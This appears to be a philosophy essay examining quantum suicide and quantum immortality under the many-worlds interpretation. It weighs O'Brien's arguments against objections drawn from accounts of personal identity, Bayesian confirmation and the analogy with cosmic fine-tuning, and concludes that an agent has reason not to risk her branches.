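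The famine that a shutdown would cause also makes it hard to tell what the citizens prefer. They are choosing between vacuum decay and famine, whereas quantum suicide is supposed to recommend death for a trivial gain. A better test would give them a switch that replaces the reactors with an equally good source of energy at no cost. Under the survival-conditioned rule, the citizens would be indifferent to using it, and they would leave the reactors running if the new source cost each of them a dollar. It seems unlikely that most people would refuse the switch, even after decades of getting used to the danger.

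The narrower principle would support leaving the reactors on only if the citizens cared about almost nobody but themselves. It covers only the utility that each citizen gets from personal experience. A mother who wants her children to grow up wants this for their sake, so under O'Brien's own principle she should count the branches where they die. In the story everyone dies at once, so nobody is left to grieve, but the children still lose their lives.

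O'Brien anticipates the objection that his citizens have normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual. He replies that we can treat their adjustment as a revealed preference, a practical test of which attitude people can live with. The forum comment *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* suggests why this reply is not enough. It imagines a pill that causes violent diarrhoea and also convinces anyone who takes it that doing so was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but their approval gives nobody else a reason to take it.

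Later approval is sometimes good evidence. A man who dreaded moving to the country and now enjoys living there has learned something about country life. O'Brien's survivors have learned what it is like to survive for twenty years beside the reactors, but nobody doubted that surviving would feel normal. The dispute is over whether the missing lives in other branches matter, and the survivors' experience provides no information about those lives. A process that kills everyone who loses always leaves only winners, whatever the losers had at stake.

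O'Brien also appeals to diachronic consistency, suggesting that people who worry at first and later change their minds are inconsistent over time. He applies the requirement only to the survivors, since their dead successors have no preferences. But counting only survivors' opinions is very close to deciding that only surviving branches matter, so this step assumes much of what the story was meant to support.

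### Counting lost experience as a loss

A long coma shows that an agent can care only about her own experiences and still object to missing some of them. Suppose she has 40 years left to live, each conscious year is worth one unit, and an unconscious year is worth nothing. A quantum event puts her into a dreamless coma for $n$ years in branches with a total weight of one half and leaves her unaffected in the rest. She will die on the same date in every branch. As long as she eventually wakes, her prospects are worth

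$$\tfrac12\times 40+\tfrac12(40-n)=40-\frac n2$$

A coma of one year reduces the value from 40 to 39.5, and a coma of 39 years reduces it to 20.5. If she never wakes from the coma, she observes nothing more in the branches where it happens. Dropping those branches brings the value back to 40, so never waking would be much better than waking for the last year of her life.

A defender could avoid this by counting her as a living successor even if she never wakes from the coma. The endless coma would then be worth 20, as we would expect. But if she died at the start of it, her branch would be excluded and the value would again be 40. The agent would have to care a great deal whether her unconscious body was alive, even though her observations would be the same either way. That makes no sense if she cares only about what she observes.

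If she counts the missing years in every case, there is no jump. The value falls steadily to 20 as the coma gets longer, and it is 20 whether she lies unconscious for 40 years or dies at the start. The calculation compares the conscious years she will have with those she could have had. It does not assume that being dead feels bad, and it does not count what happens to other people.

We should therefore reject the assumption that the agent may ignore the branches where she is dead merely because she will observe nothing there. Many-worlds may still be true, and she may still care mainly, or even only, about her own experiences. Even if she does not care about anyone who might mourn her, she has a reason to stay out of the box, because if she went in she would lose the rest of her life in half of her future branches.

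## Personal identity and what survival is evidence of

The agent would lose half of her future only if the branches where she dies are part of *her* future, and a defender of the survival-conditioned rule can question whether they are. "What will I observe?" has a clear meaning for someone with a single future, but an agent in a branching world has several successors, and it isn't obvious that she is the same person as any of them.

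After a spin measurement, one later observer has seen "up" and another has seen "down". The earlier observer might become neither, both, or only one of them. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien matches these possibilities with accounts of personal identity by Derek Parfit, Theodore Sider and David Lewis.

### Three accounts of survival

*Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Lu, 2022) applies Parfit's argument to an observer called Aristotle. After the measurement, two men lead separate lives, so they are not the same person as each other, and Aristotle cannot be the same person as both. He might be the same person as one of them, but they have equally good claims to being him, and only some trivial difference could decide between them. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity is what matters, not identity, and Aristotle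 is psychologically continuous with both men.

On Parfit's account, if the measurement instantly kills Aristotle in one branch, he has one fewer successor. The survivor remembers Aristotle's life and carries on with his plans, as he would have done without any branching, and there is no further question about whether Aristotle himself has died. This helps the defender of the survival-conditioned rule, but the account doesn't determine how much Aristotle should care about a successor in a low-weight branch. Greaves also denies that there is a further fact about which later observer will be her, and she concludes that an agent should care about all her future branches. Parfit's account is therefore compatible with the rule but doesn't support it over its rivals.

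Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, claims that a person is a momentary stage, whereas most philosophers who believe in stages take a person to be the whole series of them. On Sider's view, as *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) explains, when someone seems to have been alone in a room for an hour, the room has really held a long series of momentary people, one at a time. A stage "will" do something if a suitably connected later stage does it. Before the spin measurement, "I will see up" and "I will see down" are both true, but "I will see both up and down" is false, because no later stage sees both.

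*Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* raises a puzzle about an experimenter, Hugh, who survives in one branch and dies in the other. "Hugh will survive" and "Hugh will not survive" both seem true, yet they cannot both be. Sider's account suggests that the first sentence is true because a later stage connected to Hugh is alive. The second is true if it means that some branch contains no such stage, and false if it means that no branch contains one. Since no stage outlasts its moment, an instant death doesn't cut any stage short, and the fatal branch again means one fewer successor. Hugh can truthfully say "I will survive", but that sentence leaves out the weight of the branch where he does, so he needs some other reason to base his choice on it alone.

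David Lewis held that a person is a series of stages, and that two people can share some of their stages, as two bus routes can share a street before they separate. On this view, two people are present before the spin measurement, sharing one body and one mind. Lewis hoped this would let him agree with Parfit that mental continuity matters and with common sense that identity does. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that nobody can hold both views.

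If the unlucky observer lives for a moment after the branching, then on Lewis's account there is a second person whose life ends with that moment, so somebody dies. But if death comes at the instant of branching, there is no second person to die. Lewis counts a series of connected stages as a person only if it is not part of a longer one, and the stages before the measurement are part of the survivor's longer life. This fits Lewis's 2001 lecture, in which, according to the University of Manchester's summary, he held that surviving branches are good enough to constitute survival.

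O'Brien instead interprets the account as describing two people who are exactly alike but distinct from the start, each already on a branch with a fixed outcome. An instant death then kills one of them, and the agent cannot rule out that she is the one who dies. She is not guaranteed a successor, so the argument for the survival-conditioned rule fails for her, and she can fear the experiment as she would any other risk.

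Saunders and Wallace defend this kind of uncertainty by arguing that speakers cannot say in advance which branch is theirs. Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden object that if two people share one stage, the word "I" picks out both of them, so neither can use it to wonder which one she is. Lu raises a more basic objection, that if there is only one stage before the measurement, the agent has no fact to be ignorant of. There would be such a fact if two distinct minds depended on the same physical state, but Lu argues that this conflicts with physicalism unless quantum mechanics has hidden variables. The version of Lewis's account that gives the agent most reason to fear an instant death therefore requires facts that the quantum state does not contain.

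### After the branching, before the result

Fear of a realistic death doesn't require such facts, because some time nearly always passes between the branching and the death. During that time, the agent is like Sebens and Carroll's Alice, who has measured a spin but not yet looked at the result. Two copies of her already exist, and each can know the complete quantum state of the universe without knowing which copy she is. The Epistemic Separability Principle implies that each should use the branch weights to set her confidence about which copy she is.

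O'Brien gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether she has already received a fatal dose of radiation. Suppose she received it in a branch of weight 0.99, and an antidote is available. If she takes the antidote, her life will be worth 10 in either branch. Without it, she will soon die if she was exposed, and her life will be worth 11 if she wasn't. The numbers are the same as in the earlier gamble, but now she chooses after the branching.

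She should be 99 per cent confident that she was exposed. If she was, the healthy woman in the other branch is someone else with the same past, and that woman's survival does not continue the exposed woman's life. The three accounts agree on this. If the exposed woman does not take the antidote, then on Parfit's account nobody later will be psychologically continuous with her, on Sider's her present stage will have no successor, and on Lewis's a person's life will end. She therefore has the same reason to take the antidote as a patient in a single world.

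A defender might say that some further quantum event will let the exposed woman recover without treatment in a few tiny branches, but that is no reason to refuse the antidote. As David Lewis warned, most of those who survived this way would be badly hurt.

It is less clear what this uncertainty implies for a choice made before the branching. Peter Lewis (2006) argues in *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves* that the kinds of uncertainty Everettians appeal to are either spurious or in the wrong place to give probabilistic predictions. The copies' uncertainty does come too late to be the agent's own, but she can still take it into account, because she knows that 99 per cent of the weight will soon belong to people who need an antidote to have any future. If she cares about her successors, that is a reason not to put them in this position.

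Defenders therefore limit their claim. O'Brien calls uncertainty during the interval "a powerful objection" and confines his argument to idealised cases with no interval, such as vacuum decay. He replies that the arguments he opposes don't depend on a delay, so they should work in the idealised cases too. He also doubts that there is always a definite interval, because it may be reasonable to treat the act of looking as the measurement. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) treats quantum suicide as too contrived an exception to affect ordinary decisions, though Wallace never published the paper and warns readers not to assume he still endorses it.

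The same problem arises when nobody notices the interval. For example, a quantum event might determine whether gas will fill a sleeping agent's bedroom an hour later. For that hour there are two sleepers, and one of them will die without a successor, even though she never wonders which sleeper she is.

### Ten rounds of survival

Suppose that someone has survived ten rounds of quantum suicide, each with a weight of one half. In a single world, her chance of doing so was 1 in 1,024. Tegmark claimed that a survivor of repeated rounds would convince herself that many-worlds is true. Suppose that before the first round she gave the theory a probability of 1 per cent. Let $L$ be the probability of her evidence if many-worlds is true. By Bayes's rule, she should now give it a probability of

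$$\frac{0.01\,L}{0.01\,L+0.99\times\frac{1}{1{,}024}}$$

The answer depends on how she describes her evidence. Many-worlds implies that someone with her past survives all ten rounds, so if her evidence is "someone survived", $L=1$ and her confidence rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If her evidence is "I survived", and she uses the branch weight as its probability, $L=1/1{,}024$ and her confidence stays at 1 per cent.

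In his 2004 reply to David Lewis, Papineau argued for the second description. As O'Brien presents the argument, someone who measures a spin and sees "up" has not confirmed many-worlds, because the theory guarantees only that some version of her would see "up", not that she would be that version. Likewise, a survivor knows that she herself survived, which is no more likely under many-worlds than under any other interpretation.

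Ordinary experiments give a reason to doubt the first description. In a single world, each possible sequence of results from ten harmless spin measurements has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Under many-worlds, someone is certain to see each sequence. If "someone saw this sequence" were the right evidence, any ten measurements would raise the odds of many-worlds by a factor of 1,024, whatever the results.

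The survivor should also consider whether the gun is broken. Suppose that she initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it could never fire. If she lives in a single world, ten survivals raise this to about 51 per cent:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times\frac{1}{1{,}024}}\approx 0.51$$

A believer in many-worlds who uses branch weights gets the same answer. But if her evidence is only that someone survived, that outcome was certain whether or not the gun worked, so even a thousand survivals would give her no reason to have the gun inspected. In O'Brien's story about the fusion reactors, people who accept Papineau's argument suspect that the theory predicting vacuum decay is wrong, which seems sensible after twenty uneventful years.

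### The parallel with fine-tuning

O'Brien's reply begins with a puzzle in cosmology. Almost any significant change to the physical constants would apparently make the universe unable to support life. Some philosophers and physicists explain why our universe does support life by supposing that there are a great many universes with different constants. Some of these universes would permit life by chance, and observers could only find themselves in one of those.

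The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that the many-universes explanation of fine-tuning explains the wrong fact. Many universes make it likely that *some* universe permits life, but no more likely that *this* one does. Papineau's argument has the same structure, with "I survived" in place of "this universe permits life". O'Brien concludes that either both arguments succeed or both fail. This is awkward for many Everettians, because Wallace, Carroll and Papineau himself have indicated that they find the many-universes explanation viable.

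The more general description still has defenders. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, asks why reality contains any history with life, rather than why our exact evolutionary history occurred. If histories with life are rare enough, life would be surprising if there were only one history, but almost certain to occur somewhere if there were many.

Papineau could say that the two cases differ because the agent existed before the first round, so she can treat her existence as background knowledge and ask how likely she was to survive. Nobody existed beforehand to ask whether our universe would permit life. O'Brien answers that this move relies on a questionable view of identity. If a shipwreck kills all but one of 1,024 passengers, the survivor can be surprised that she was the lucky one, because it might have been any of 1,023 other people. But on Parfit's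 and Sider's accounts, there was only one person before quantum suicide. Afterwards "I" can refer only to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology, and she learns nothing new from it.

He accepts that an ordinary spin measurement is different. An observer who sees "up" learns which branch she is in, because she might have found herself in the other. In quantum suicide, she could not have found herself in any other branch. O'Brien concludes that Papineau needs the version of Lewis's account with two distinct people from the start. That version requires extra facts about identity, which do not suit Everettians such as Carroll and Wallace, who accept little beyond the quantum state.

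The comparison with fine-tuning is a serious challenge to Papineau, but he doesn't need those extra facts. An Everettian already needs a rule for what ordinary experiments confirm, and the natural rule counts each record by its branch weight. A record of ten survivals has a weight of 1/1,024, the same as its probability in a single world, so it does not favour many-worlds. This calculation depends only on the weight and contents of the record, not on who the survivor was all along, but it assumes that branch weights can work as probabilities. *Against Many Worlds* argues that no approach to deriving the Born rule in the theory can succeed. If that is right, Everettians have trouble learning from any experiment, including this one.

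O'Brien could reply that the survivor should rescale the weights to cover only branches that contain an observer. That makes $L=1$ again, but it also makes the evidence depend on something she never sees. Suppose that in each fatal branch the agent lives for one second after the gun fires. She could then have had a different experience, so by O'Brien's standard her survival is ordinary evidence and her confidence stays at 1 per cent. If we remove that second from the fatal branches, her confidence should rise to 91 per cent, although her own ten rounds were the same. This is not a contradiction, because the strength of evidence can depend on what else someone might have observed, but the effect is large for a difference of one second in somebody else's life.

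### Choosing before the first round

Even if O'Brien is right that the survivor should be 91 per cent confident of many-worlds, she still needs to know how to value branches where she dies before she can decide whether to play an eleventh round. Her evidence concerns the physics and doesn't supply that value. O'Brien separates the two questions, allowing that survival might confirm many-worlds without giving anyone a reason to expect to survive next time. Similarly, someone who already believes in many-worlds on theoretical grounds could follow the survival-conditioned rule and agree with Papineau that surviving proves nothing.

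The agent also cannot simply adopt the survivor's later confidence in advance. The Reflection principle requires a person's present confidence to match the confidence they expect to have later. In *Probability, Self-Location and Quantum Branching*, Peter Lewis (2008) argues that if probability applies to measurement results in many-worlds at all, it must measure uncertainty about one's own location, and that such probabilities typically violate Reflection. An observer may be certain before a measurement that both results will occur, and later be unsure which one occurred in her branch. Earlier and later confidence can therefore differ under branching even when nobody's life is at stake.

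Even an agent who follows the survival-conditioned rule has a strong reason not to use the experiment to find out whether many-worlds is true. The rule relies on a guaranteed successor, which she has only if the theory is true. If she gives it a probability of 1 per cent, then her chance of dying in the only world there is comes to

$$0.99\times\frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}\approx 0.989$$

She could reduce this risk by first becoming nearly certain of many-worlds in some other way, but then she would learn very little from the experiment.
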